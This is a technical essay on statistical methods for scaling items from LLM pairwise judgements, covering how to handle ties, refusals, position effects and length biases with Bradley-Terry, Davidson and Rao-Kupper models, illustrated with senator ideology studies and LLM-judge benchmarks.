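A matchup can end without a clear winner in four ways. The judge may call the two items equal, decline to compare them, or name a different winner when the order changes, and sometimes the extraction step finds no label at all. A script can easily record all four as a tie, although they provide very different evidence about the trait:

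| Event | Evidence about the trait | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| The judge calls the items equal | The gap is small | Half a win each, or a model with ties |
| The judge declines to compare them | Usually none about which item has more | Missing, then reword the question |
| The winner changes with the order | The gap is small relative to the position effect | Keep both answers and their order |
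| The reply yields no label | None | Missing |

### Refusals and answers of "neither"

The meaning of "neither" depends on the trait. Aversion to a political party has a natural zero, since a tweet can express none. When Wu and colleagues scaled tweets, they told GPT-3.5 to answer "Neither" or "Tie" if two tweets expressed equal aversion or none. Tweets without aversion tended to tie with each other, so their scores clumped together, as they should. These ties were probably common, since human coders found aversion to Republicans in 33.9% of the tweets in the wider collection. If the scaled tweets had the same mix, about 44% of random pairs would contain two tweets without it.

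Ideology has no natural zero, but ChatGPT placed two Republican senators relative to the political centre when it replied that neither was more liberal because both were conservative. The Bradley-Terry model can't use that information because it only deals with differences between items. Recording the reply as a tie implies that the two senators are close together, which ChatGPT didn't say.

The label "Tie" also varied in meaning within *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*. For ideology and gun control, it covered refusals as well as real ties. For abortion, the extraction prompt asked for "Tie" only if the reply described the two as equally pro-choice or equally pro-life, so a refusal fit none of the permitted answers. Its final label depended on how the team corrected it by hand.

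It is better to give the judge separate labels for "equal" and "cannot compare". Dropping refusals is fairly safe if they depend only on which two items are in the pair. It causes errors if they depend on which item would have won, and counting them as half-wins can make those errors worse. In the earlier example, a politician would win 80 of 100 matchups, but the judge declines to answer half of those 80. Dropping the refusals lowers the log-odds of winning from 1.39 to 0.69, and counting them as half-wins lowers it to 0.41.

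### Two models with a tie outcome

For real ties, half-win coding is the usual choice. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* calls it a common heuristic and prefers models that give ties a probability of their own, as that 2026 paper does with a model that Roger Davidson published in 1970. If πᵢ is e raised to the power of item i's score λᵢ, Davidson's probabilities are:

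P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

The tie parameter ν (nu) controls how common ties are. At ν = 0 there are none, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. At ν = 1, two equal items tie a third of the time. Ties become rarer as the gap between two items grows, because √(πᵢπⱼ) shrinks relative to πᵢ + πⱼ.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that Davidson's model separates whether a matchup ends in a tie from who wins if it doesn't. When there is no tie, each side's chance of winning follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry equation exactly. If Davidson's model is correct, a researcher can therefore drop the ties and still recover the right gaps on average, although with less data.

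The main alternative is a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) recounts their reasoning, which starts from a judge that can't detect small differences. The judge gets a noisy impression of the gap between two items and names a winner only if that impression exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it declares a tie.

The choice between the models matters because the same coding rule distorts their gaps differently. In the table below, equal items tie a third of the time under both models. Each entry is the gap that a researcher would infer from the long-run results of a single pair:

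| True gap | Davidson, half-wins | Davidson, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, half-wins | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 2.52 | 4.00 | 3.78 | 4.67 |

For example, with a true gap of 2 and ν = 1, Davidson's formula gives 66.5% wins, 24.5% ties and 9.0% losses. Counting each tie as half a win gives a winning share of 78.8%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.31.

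Half-win coding therefore shrinks Davidson's gaps by about a third, but almost evenly. The inferred gap is 66% of the true one at a gap of 1 and 63% at a gap of 4. This helps explain why Turner and Firth found in 2012 that half-win scores correlate highly with those from models that handle ties explicitly, a result the senator study cites in defence of half-wins. A correlation doesn't change when every score shrinks by the same proportion. The senator study also rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes any even compression.

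If the judge compares every pair equally often, Davidson's model ranks items by their points, with two for a win and one for a tie (*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, 2019). Coding a tie as half a win for each item produces the same ranking.

Dropping ties can change the ranking because it discards evidence that two items are close. A senator with 2 wins and 99 ties is probably near the middle of the scale. Without the ties, the senator has 2 wins and no losses, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the score is infinite.

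To choose between the two models, a researcher can group pairs by their fitted gap and compare the predicted and actual tie rates. With the settings in the table, 12% of matchups at a gap of 4 end in a tie under Davidson's model, compared with 3% under Rao and Kupper's.

### When ties gather in one group

The defence of half-wins rests on the assumption that ties depend on the gap between two items in the same way across the whole scale. That assumption fails when the judge is asked which of two Republicans is more liberal. Suppose the judge answers "neither" for 80% of Republican pairs and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model, while pairs of Democrats never tie. A true gap of 1 is then estimated correctly for two Democrats but shrinks to 0.19 for two Republicans, because the more conservative Republican gets only 54.6% of the points.

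The correlation with the true scale could still be high, because it would depend mostly on the distance between the parties. But a reader would conclude that Democrats are about five times as spread out as Republicans, even though the true spread is the same in both parties.

Switching to Davidson's model doesn't solve this if all pairs share one tie parameter. With ν at 4/3, which makes 40% of even matchups ties, the Democratic gap is 1.68, still more than five times the Republican gap of 0.31. Using a separate tie parameter for pairs of Republicans or dropping the "neither" answers would largely remove the distortion, but either would leave only a fifth of the Republican matchups to determine the order. The team instead asked a better question, which keeps all the matchups.

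The gun control scale is worth checking for the same problem. The team asked which senator in each pair was more likely to support gun control, even when both were Republicans. This wording doesn't presuppose that either senator supports it, so it may have produced fewer answers of "neither". Counting ties by party would show whether the problem occurred, and it takes a few minutes once the labels exist.

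### What a forced choice hides

A researcher who avoids ties by requiring the judge to pick a winner can't tell from the data how often the judge would have called a tie, as Zhang and colleagues prove in the BayesJudge study. Suppose the judge picks A in 60% of forced choices. With a tie option, it might have picked A 60% of the time and B 40%, or it might have picked A 30% of the time, B 20% and "tie" 50%. In the second case A still wins 60% of the comparisons that have a winner (30 out of 50). In general, if ties take up a share u, the factor (1 − u) multiplies both items' shares and cancels when the researcher looks only at winners.

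That version of the proof assumes that the judge splits its forced choices in the same proportion as its free ones. In a second version, the judge breaks ties at random. If it is equally likely to pick either option, A's observed share is its real wins plus half the ties. An observed share of 60% could then come from 60% wins, 40% losses and no ties, or from 20% wins, 80% ties and no losses.

Breaking ties with a fair coin gives the same expected result as half-win coding but adds noise. Forcing a choice therefore doesn't avoid the compression, and it removes the tie counts needed to correct it.

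Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proof with 1,000 simulated comparisons, of which about a fifth were ties. When the labels included ties, the squared error of the estimated tie parameter fell to about 0.1 and the bias in the tie probability vanished. When the simulation relabelled each tie at random as a win for A or B, the error stayed about ten times higher, and the estimated tie probability was about 10 percentage points too low at the end. Because the data came from the study's own model, the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show how real judges behave when forced to choose.

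A dispute about the values of language models shows how much the tie option can matter. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They concluded that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair, so every country scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences result largely from how the researcher asks.

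However, GPT-4o may have answered "no preference" because it was indifferent, or because it had learned in training to avoid ranking human lives, in which case the answer was closer to a refusal. Position alone can't explain the forced ranking, because the team asked about each pair in both orders, and a pure position effect would have averaged out to 0.50 for every country. So the forced answers may reflect weak preferences that don't show up when the model can choose a neutral answer. Whether these belong on the scale depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

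### Flipped answers as indifference

Forced choices also produce flips. Mazeika and colleagues interpret these as ties, arguing that a model with no preference picks one letter as a default. On pairs without a stable winner, GPT-4o often picked "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over the two orders turns such a flip into a 50–50 split, as a tie should be recorded.

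In the study, averaging over both orders made the fitted scale much better at predicting held-out choices across many models. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. But it consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000, so its choices clearly depended on the options as well as their order.

An ordinary position effect could also explain both results. Averaging over the two orders reduces its influence, so predictions should improve whether or not the flips reflect indifference. A position effect also changes the answer when two items are close but not when they are far apart, which fits the car example. A stronger test would have compared averaging with a model that includes a position term.

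Cai and colleagues take that second approach and rank the items by the scores left after removing each judge's position effect. On this reading, a flip means that the gap between two items was too small to overcome the judge's preference for a position, but the items need not be equal.

In an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, scoring a flip as a tie changes nothing, because each item gets one win in total either way. The two scoring methods produce different scales only when the model includes an order term. With a position effect of 2, pooling both orders without that term turns true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 into 0.45, 1.05 and 2.74, so the smallest gaps shrink the most proportionally. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, including the term changes the spacing but not the ranking.

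### Data that could separate the two readings

Repeating forced choices can't show whether a judge has a position effect or is breaking ties in favour of the first item. In Rao and Kupper's model, the log-odds that A wins outright are the gap between A and B minus the judge's threshold, t, and the log-odds that A either wins or ties are the gap plus t. Suppose the judge is forced to choose and names the first item whenever it would have called a tie. The log-odds of choosing A are then the gap plus t when A comes first and the gap minus t when A comes second. A judge with a position effect of t has the same equations.

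Adding a tie option can help show why answers flip with the order. If the judge flips because it has no way to record a tie, it should now answer "tie" in both orders, but if a position effect causes the flips, it should keep naming different winners. Zhang and colleagues show that the tie parameter and the position effect can be estimated together, because the tie parameter cancels out of the log-odds of A against B, leaving only the gap between them and the position effect.

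Their data on news summaries point to a position effect for at least one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer "tie", but in most cases where its verdict changed with the order, it chose whichever summary came second. It may have been reluctant to use the tie option. A researcher can check this by including pairs of identical texts, which the judge should call ties if it ever uses that label.

Changing the prompt is another way to test whether the favoured position is only a placeholder. If it is, a prompt that reverses the favoured position should make the same pairs flip in the opposite direction. On the writing samples, a change of prompt reversed the main direction of DeepSeek-V3's flips, which partly fits this pattern. But the totals aren't enough to tell whether the same pairs flipped, so researchers should save the result for every pair.

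Slightly improving one option can show whether a flip means the two options are exactly equal. Suppose GPT-4o also flipped between the car and $2,500, and between the car and $4,000. It would surely prefer $4,000 to $2,500, so it couldn't be exactly indifferent between the car and both sums. The flips would instead cover a range of differences in value too small to decide the answer, and scoring each flip as 50–50 would hide that $4,000 ranks above $2,500.

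Ties and order effects don't explain all inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that random noise around a single ranking could not explain contradictory choices, even with the prompt and the order of presentation held fixed. A judge might, for example, rank senators by economic policy in some matchups and by social policy in others. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns that Bradley-Terry and Davidson's model both force such conflicting preferences onto a single scale, which can distort the ranking. Adding a tie parameter or an order term would not fix this distortion.

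## Fitting a scale that allows for position

If a script always names items in list order and the model ignores order, part of the position effect ends up in the scores. For a complete set of matchups, a short calculation shows how much. The item at place k in a list of n comes first against the n − k items below it and second against the k − 1 items above it. A least-squares fit to the log-odds, which is close to maximum likelihood when the position effect is small, adds δ/n to an item's score each time it comes first and subtracts δ/n each time it comes second. The total is

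shift of item k = δ(n + 1 − 2k) / n

With five items and a position effect of 0.5, the shifts are +0.4, +0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The scale would therefore rank five equally conservative senators in alphabetical order. Maximum likelihood gives the same shifts to within 0.01.

The position effect adds little to the gap between neighbours in the list. With 102 senators and the same position effect, the false gap is 0.01 between two adjacent names and 0.99 between the first and last. At a position effect of 2, the formula puts the ends of the list at about +2 and −2. The actual fit puts them further apart, because the formula's scores predict that the first senator wins 83% of matchups, while the judge picks that senator in 88%.

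Sorting the list by something other than the alphabet can bias the scale more. If the script names every Republican before every Democrat and the parties are equal in size, the position effect adds δ to the average gap between the parties. If the list follows an older ideology score, a judge that favours the first position will spread the new scores further apart in the order of the old ones. The new scores will then correlate well with the old ones partly because of the order the script used.

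Repeating the matchups in the same order only measures this tilt more precisely. Randomising the order of each pair removes the pattern but leaves a chance imbalance, because an item may come first more often than second. The typical shift in an item's score is δ√(n − 1)/n, or 0.05 for 102 senators with a position effect δ of 0.5. The ordinary standard error of each score would be about 0.2, so the imbalance matters little in a study of that size. With five items and the same position effect, the typical shift is 0.2, half the largest shift under list order. Asking every pair in both orders reduces the shift to zero.

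*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared the same three approaches for a related problem, where a judge picks a score from a rubric and may favour some scores because of their place in the list. Scores averaged over ten random orders agreed with human ratings about as well as scores averaged over ten exactly balanced orders. A fixed order was clearly worse only for strongly biased judges. Averaging over about three random orders gave most of the gain.

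### Adding an order term

Sports statisticians had already dealt with this problem, since the home team tends to win more often than its strength alone would predict. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe Davidson and Beaver's 1977 solution, which adds the position effect δ to the Bradley-Terry model. This raises an item's log-odds when it comes first and lowers them by the same amount when it comes second.

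Any logistic regression software can fit this model. The data have one row per answer, with an outcome of 1 if the first item won and 0 if the second did. Each item has a column, which contains +1 when the item comes first, −1 when it comes second and 0 when it is absent. The intercept is the position effect, δ. The plain Bradley-Terry model has no intercept, so it assumes that δ is zero.

At the maximum-likelihood solution, each item's expected wins still equal its actual wins. The extra equation makes the expected number of wins for the first position equal the actual number, so the model reproduces the first-choice rate exactly. The estimated position effect also depends on the gaps between items. A first-choice rate of 56% implies a position effect of 0.24 if all the pairs are evenly matched, but 2 if the items in every pair are 4 apart.

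Published position effects need converting before they can be compared. A δ of 1 corresponds to a γ of 2.7 in Butler and Whelan's notation, because they multiply the odds by γ instead of adding δ to the log-odds. The same δ corresponds to a β of 0.5 in the model by Zhang and colleagues, and to an α of 2 in Glickman's model (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*. The software described in *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) reverses the sign, so a negative value favours the first item.

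### When the data can separate position from the trait

The order term only helps if the data can distinguish a position effect from a difference in the trait. Cai and colleagues give an exact condition for this in *DIAL*. The comparison graph must be connected, and at least one closed loop must have a nonzero order sum. To find a loop's order sum, the researcher follows compared pairs from any item in the loop back to itself, adding 1 for each step from the first-shown item to the second-shown item and subtracting 1 for each step the other way.

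Suppose a researcher compares 50 new speeches with 50 reference speeches, always puts the new speech first, and makes no comparisons within either group. Every loop then alternates between new and reference speeches. Steps from new to reference add 1 and steps back subtract 1, so every order sum is zero and the design fails. If the new speeches win 73% of the time, they may score 1 higher on the scale with no position effect, or the two groups may be equal with a position effect of 1. Both explanations predict the same answers to every comparison made. The ranking among the new speeches is still usable, because the unknown shift is the same for all of them.

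*MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human video won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. A researcher who ran only the first order would have concluded that the judge slightly preferred human editing. If all pairs are treated as alike, the two rates imply a position effect of about 0.8 logits and a human win rate of 36% once that effect is removed. Repeated runs in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time, so repeats would not have revealed the position effect.

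A single swapped pair is enough to make the speech design pass. The step from a new speech to a reference speech adds 1 in the original order, and the step back adds another 1 because the reference speech now comes first, so the order sum of this two-step loop is 2. But one swapped answer gives very little information about the position effect. If the original comparisons are plentiful, the standard error of the estimated effect is roughly 1/√r for r swapped answers about closely matched pairs, which is 0.2 with 25 answers and 0.1 with 100.

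Some designs satisfy the condition without any swaps. A complete set of matchups in alphabetical order does, because it contains loops of three items, and the three steps of +1 or −1 in such a loop can't add up to zero. If A, B and C are equal and the position effect is 1, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Without a position effect, the first two would add up to the third. Their sum exceeds it by 1, which is the position effect. A researcher who has already run an alphabetical study and saved the order can refit the model with an order term before paying for new calls.

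That correction works only if the gaps add up exactly apart from the position effect, and other errors can prevent this. In the earlier example of 5% extraction errors, A led B by 3 and B led C by 3, but the observed gaps were 2.28 for each of those pairs and 2.90 for A over C. If the list runs in the order A, B, C, the fit counts the discrepancy as a position effect of 1.66, although the judge has none. The fitted distance from A to C drops to 1.23, although the true distance is 6. If the list order is unrelated to the trait, such discrepancies go in both directions and largely cancel. Swapped pairs avoid the problem because they measure the position effect without relying on the gaps to add up.

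The condition also doesn't rule out infinite estimates of the scores or position effect, which can occur when a judge is very one-sided. Butler and Whelan provide an algorithm that detects these cases when the model has an order term.

### Why averaging the two orders isn't enough

Researchers often ask each pair in both orders, average the results and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This cancels the advantage of coming first, but it also shrinks the gaps between items. With a position effect of 2, the numbers are:

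| True gap between A and B | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91.7% | 16.8% | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 2.74 |

Averaging the log-odds would give the right answer. In the first row they are 2.4 and −1.6, and their average is 0.4. Averaging the two percentages gives a result too close to 50%, because a probability can't go above 1. When A already wins nearly every time, coming first can raise its win rate only slightly, while coming second can still lower it a lot. The researcher usually can't average the log-odds for each pair, because with a single yes-or-no answer in each order, the observed win rate is 0 or 1 and its log-odds are infinite. Fitting the order term solves this by estimating one position effect from all the pairs together.

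For a given position effect, small gaps shrink by a roughly constant proportion. They keep 94% of their true size when the effect is 0.5, 79% when it is 1 and 42% when it is 2. Large gaps lose a nearly fixed amount, at most 1.3 when the effect is 2. A researcher looking for clusters could therefore find some that the position effect helped to create.

The averaged gaps also don't add up. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the averaged gaps are 1.05 each, for a total of 2.10, but the direct comparison of A and C gives 2.74. Cai and colleagues prove that once three items have all been compared with each other, Bradley-Terry scores can almost never reproduce the averaged probabilities exactly. They add that the closest fit may still be good, and that when the position effect is small, averaging is almost a simple rescaling.

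If the judge sees every pair in both orders, the ranking stays accurate despite position effects. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, had 15 judges compare pairs of answers from sets of 30, in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had position effects of about 1.4, yet an ordinary fit without an order term found all five of the best answers in every set they judged, though Sonnet judged only three sets and Opus only one.

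When a study uses only some of the possible pairs, averaging over the two orders can change the ranking, even if the judge sees each sampled pair in both orders. Suppose four items have true scores of 0, 2, 3.5 and 4, the position effect is 2, and the judge compares 0 with 3.5, 0 with 2, and 2 with 4. After averaging, the item at 3.5 scores 2.27, from one direct comparison. The item at 4 scores only 2.10, the sum of two steps of 1.05, so it falls to second place. Adding an order term to the model corrects the ranking. Studies that sample their pairs therefore have more reason to include an order term than studies that use every pair.

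### Tests with one-sided data

Cai and colleagues tested order terms on more than 410,000 real judgements, which they collected from 21 judges on three benchmarks with human labels: Chatbot Arena (answers to general questions), MT-Bench and PandaLM (answers to instructions). They scaled the chatbots that had written the answers, 20 in Chatbot Arena, 6 in MT-Bench and 5 in PandaLM. They asked about each pair of answers in both orders, then discarded some of the data to imitate a study with a lopsided design.

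The main test of *DIAL* used the five judges that were most inconsistent when the order was swapped, and kept all their judgements from one order but only 5% from the other. The method with an order term remained stable on all three benchmarks, while pooling the judgements without regard to order gave much worse predictions of people's choices. A further test added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content. The pooled fit and a version of *DIAL* without its order term both got worse, but the full version remained stable.

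On Chatbot Arena, the order term still worked when the team reduced the share of swapped answers to zero. The loop condition explains why: the judges had compared nearly every pair of the 20 chatbots, so the data contained many three-item loops. These results don't extend to designs such as the one with new and reference speeches.

The tests measured the whole of *DIAL*, which also adjusts the scale using 60 to 300 human labels, so its accuracy can't all be due to the order term. The comparison with the version without that term is more informative. The artificial judges were also an easy case because their position effect was constant, exactly matching the model's assumption.

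A simulation with ten items and four judges isolates the position effect better. One item in each pair came first 75% of the time. With 20,000 comparisons, the typical error in the estimated position effects was 0.04, compared with 0.68 for methods that assumed no position effect.

*DIAL* treats answers as independent in its basic model, but it groups all of one judge's answers about a pair, in either order, when computing confidence intervals. Standard errors from ordinary software need the same correction.

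### Biases that comparisons can't reveal

Xu and colleagues show that adding a term for another bias, such as a preference for longer texts, fails when each item has its own score. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every long essay. A model with a length effect of 0.5 predicts exactly the same answers as a model with no length effect in which every long essay has a score 0.5 higher, so more comparisons can't distinguish the two. Position is different because it changes between comparisons of the same pair, while an essay's length stays the same.

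The team checked this on 48 sets of comparisons by four judges, changing the assumed length effect and refitting the scores each time. The fit was equally good at every value, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest ones. (The texts differed in added elaboration, which made them longer without changing the facts.)

Bayesian software will still return an estimate of the length effect, but the estimate comes from the prior, which is the researcher's assumption about likely values before seeing the data. The usual prior implies that length and quality are unrelated, so the software attributes any association between them to bias. This worked when Xu and colleagues made length and quality unrelated by design. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction increased the proportion of the five best answers that the ranking identified, from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, where people tended to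 rate longer summaries higher, the same correction reduced that proportion from 52% to 43%.

One solution is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long version. The two versions share a quality score, so any consistent preference between them reveals the length effect. Another is to collect some trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials at each sample size. The check was also conservative. With 40 trusted comparisons, only 59% of the corrections passed in sets where length was irrelevant to quality.

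Fame poses the same problem in a study of senators. If the judge tends to call better-known senators more extreme, no number of matchups between names can separate fame from ideology. The researcher would have to vary fame while holding the voting record fixed, perhaps by describing the same votes with and without the senator's name.

Position may not be the largest bias. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) tested five judges and measured style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, compared with position biases of at most 0.04. An order term leaves style biases in the scores.

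### Is one position effect enough?

In the standard model, a judge's position effect is the same in every matchup. The model can fit data in which verdicts flip less often when items are far apart on the scale, but not data in which the position effect itself varies between pairs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests that the position effect can vary a great deal between questions. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could be chance, yet 24 of the 29 showed a significant position effect. A single position effect near zero would fit the total but few of the individual questions. The questions were unrelated, so the effect may vary less among items of one kind, such as senators.

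The harm from this variation depends on whether it follows a pattern. Cai and colleagues simulated position effects that varied at random from pair to pair, while the fitted model still assumed one effect per judge. As the standard deviation of this variation rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation with the true scores fell only from about 0.98 to 0.93, because random variation mostly averages out over an item's many opponents.

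Position effects that vary systematically between pairs can bias the scores even when they average to zero. Suppose a judge has a position effect of +1 for pairs of Democrats, −1 for pairs of Republicans and none for mixed pairs, and the script lists each pair in alphabetical order. With 50 senators in each party and their names well mixed in the alphabet, the estimated overall effect is about zero. But the alphabetically first Democrat gains about 0.5 and the last loses about 0.5, while the reverse happens to the Republicans. Asking about every pair in both orders removes this bias even if no one knows it exists, so the order term is best used together with swaps.

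Swapped pairs also allow a simple test of whether the position effect is constant. If it is, the earlier estimate from the flips, half the logarithm of F/S, should be about the same across groups of pairs. Suppose close pairs produce 80 first-place flips and 20 second-place flips, which gives an estimate of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.13. If distant pairs produce 15 of each, their estimate is 0 with a standard error of 0.18. The difference is about three times its standard error, so a single position effect would be hard to justify. The researcher can repeat the test for short and long texts, or for pairs within and between parties.

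If the position effect varies, the model can include the pattern. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends the home-advantage model to other features of a contest. For example, the position effect could be δ₀ + δ₁ × (combined length of the two texts). The data can identify δ₁, even though they can't identify a preference for long texts, because the δ₁ term changes sign when the texts swap positions.

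Glickman lets the order effect depend on the average strength of the two competitors. The idea comes from chess, where stronger players may make better use of the white pieces, although 11,802 decisive games gave only weak evidence of this. A political study could use the same model to test whether the position effect is larger at the conservative end of the scale. The model has one more parameter than the constant-effect model and reduces to it when that parameter is zero, so the two are easy to compare.

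The most flexible version that Butler and Whelan describe gives every item its own position effect by treating "Booker shown first" and "Booker shown second" as two competitors. For 102 senators, this raises the number of free parameters from 102 to 203. The standard test statistic is twice the improvement in log-likelihood. If the simpler model is right and the answers are independent, this statistic averages about 101 and exceeds 125 only 5% of the time. Fitting this many parameters requires a lot of data, so the simpler groupings are usually a better place to start.

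A position effect from another study is a poor substitute for any of these estimates. Xu and colleagues obtained +0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the same model had an estimated effect of −4.7 on news summaries.

### An unstable fit and its cause

Li reports that a "biased Bradley-Terry model" gave erratic error estimates, which could discourage researchers from using an order term. The scores kept rising and never converged, so Li stopped the procedure once the ranking no longer changed. The estimated bias varied with the random starting scores. For ChatGPT on short poems, one start gave 0.05, while the most common estimates over 200 starts were between 0.24 and 0.26. Many estimates for other judges and texts were at the edge of the permitted range of 0 to 0.5.

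Despite its name, this model has no order term. It subtracts the bias from the log-odds of whichever text wins, regardless of which came first, and its table of wins already combines the two orders. With a bias of 0.5, two equal texts would each have a 38% chance of beating the other, which leaves 24% of the probability unaccounted for.

This also explains why the scores never settled. The update for each text treats that text as the disadvantaged one, so the expected wins summed over all texts are always fewer than the number of comparisons. The actual wins sum to exactly that number. No set of scores can satisfy the equations, so every score keeps rising.

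Li also chose the bias that gave the smallest spread of scores or, in a second version, the largest, rather than the one that best explained the answers. There is no particular reason to expect either rule to find the true position effect. The search range was also too narrow, because it stopped at 0.5 and excluded negative values. Under the standard model, Gemini's 88% flip rate on slogans would require a position effect of at least 2.7 in either direction.

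Li's data would suit a model with a real order term well, because they include every pair in both orders, three times each. The likelihood for that model has a single peak, so when the estimates are finite, they don't depend on the starting values.

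## Spacing and uncertainty when the judge almost never wavers

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the distance between two items from how inconsistently the judge chooses between them. If the judge always chooses the same item, its answers set no upper limit on that distance. The judge in *JEV versus LLMs* rarely changed its answer when a request was repeated. With a judge this consistent, the ranking may be clear while much of the spacing comes from the fitting method.

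### Perfect order and infinite scores

Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and A over C. If neighbouring items are 1 apart, the Bradley-Terry model gives these three answers a combined probability of 47%. At gaps of 5 the probability is 98.7%, and at gaps of 10 it is 99.99%. Larger gaps always fit better, so no finite set of scores is best, which statisticians call separation.

Ford's condition requires that, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. These answers fail it because A never loses to B or C. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025) warns that when the likelihood has no maximum, there are no estimated scores to rank the items by. When the order is perfect, the win totals still give the ranking, but they don't measure how far apart the items are.

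If the judge answers every pair once and never declares a tie, the condition for maximum likelihood can hold only if every item belongs to at least one inconsistent cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reversing one answer between neighbours in a perfect order isn't enough, because it only produces a different perfect order.

Separation can also affect only part of a scale, such as the distance between the parties when no Democrat ever beats a Republican. Even human disagreement doesn't always prevent separation in small samples. When Cai and colleagues fitted scores for 20 chatbots to human votes, 800 comparisons, or about four for each of the 190 pairs, was the smallest sample size at which the scores were finite in every random split of the data.

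### Finite scores from a penalty

Bias-reduced estimation adds a penalty to the likelihood that grows without limit as the win probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the estimated scores stay finite as long as the comparison graph is connected. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* gives the method's purpose as removing the largest part of the bias in maximum-likelihood scores, which makes the finite scores a useful by-product. The CRAN manual, *Package {BradleyTerry2}*, describes the penalty as a Jeffreys prior, a standard prior derived from the model itself. Bias reduction is off by default in the package.

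For a single pair, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a win to each side. If A wins all m calls, the estimated gap is

ln((m + 0.5) / 0.5)

| Calls, all won by A | Estimated gap | Implied win probability | Usual 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 75% | −3.4 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 87.5% | −1.5 to 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.04 | 95.5% | 0.1 to 6.0 |

If the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the last nine calls add no information. Yet counting them nearly triples the gap, and the interval no longer includes zero.

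In a larger study, the penalty adds a little artificial evidence to every pair, split equally between the two sides. The total equals one artificial answer per free score, so a study of 102 senators has 101 artificial answers and 5,151 real ones. This barely changes the scores of items with mixed records, but it determines any distance for which the real answers are all on one side.

For example, suppose there are 51 Republicans and 51 Democrats with no differences within either party, and a judge names the Republican in all 2,601 mixed matchups. Bias-reduced estimation puts the parties about 8.5 apart after one run. Running the same script twice more, with identical results, increases the distance to about 9.6.

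The main alternative is a Bayesian prior, an explicit assumption about how spread out the scores are likely to be. The estimated scores still depend on it. If each score has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable gap after one win is 0.67. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 2.05. Estimating the standard deviation from the answers doesn't remove this dependence when they form a perfect order, because a wider spread always fits better. The R package for writing samples, Mercer's *pairwiseLLM* (2026), offers both Bayesian and conventional fits.

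### What a gap between scores means

*Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* defends pairwise comparison partly on the ground that it produces a scale with meaningful distances, whereas a ranking gives only the order. This holds if the judge's answers to repeated matchups vary more for senators who are closer together, but not if its answers never vary.

Suppose a judge always calls Tom Cotton more conservative than Elizabeth Warren, and Warren more conservative than Bernie Sanders. The bias-reduced fit puts Warren halfway between the other two. With one call per pair, both gaps are 1.03, and with ten they are 3.04. Any three items in perfect order get these scores, because the fit uses only the win totals. Adding more senators between Warren and Cotton would widen the gap between them, but its size would then reflect how many senators the researcher listed rather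 than how far apart the two are ideologically.

This problem affects the senator study less, because ChatGPT-3.5 ran at a temperature of 1 and could also produce ties. Its gun control scale still calls for some caution, because no Republican overlaps with any Democrat on it. Matchups between the parties may therefore have been almost entirely one-sided. If so, the penalty set much of the distance between the parties. That distance also strengthens the correlation between the gun control and ideology scores, which is −0.943 across all senators but only −0.684 among Republicans and −0.570 among Democrats.

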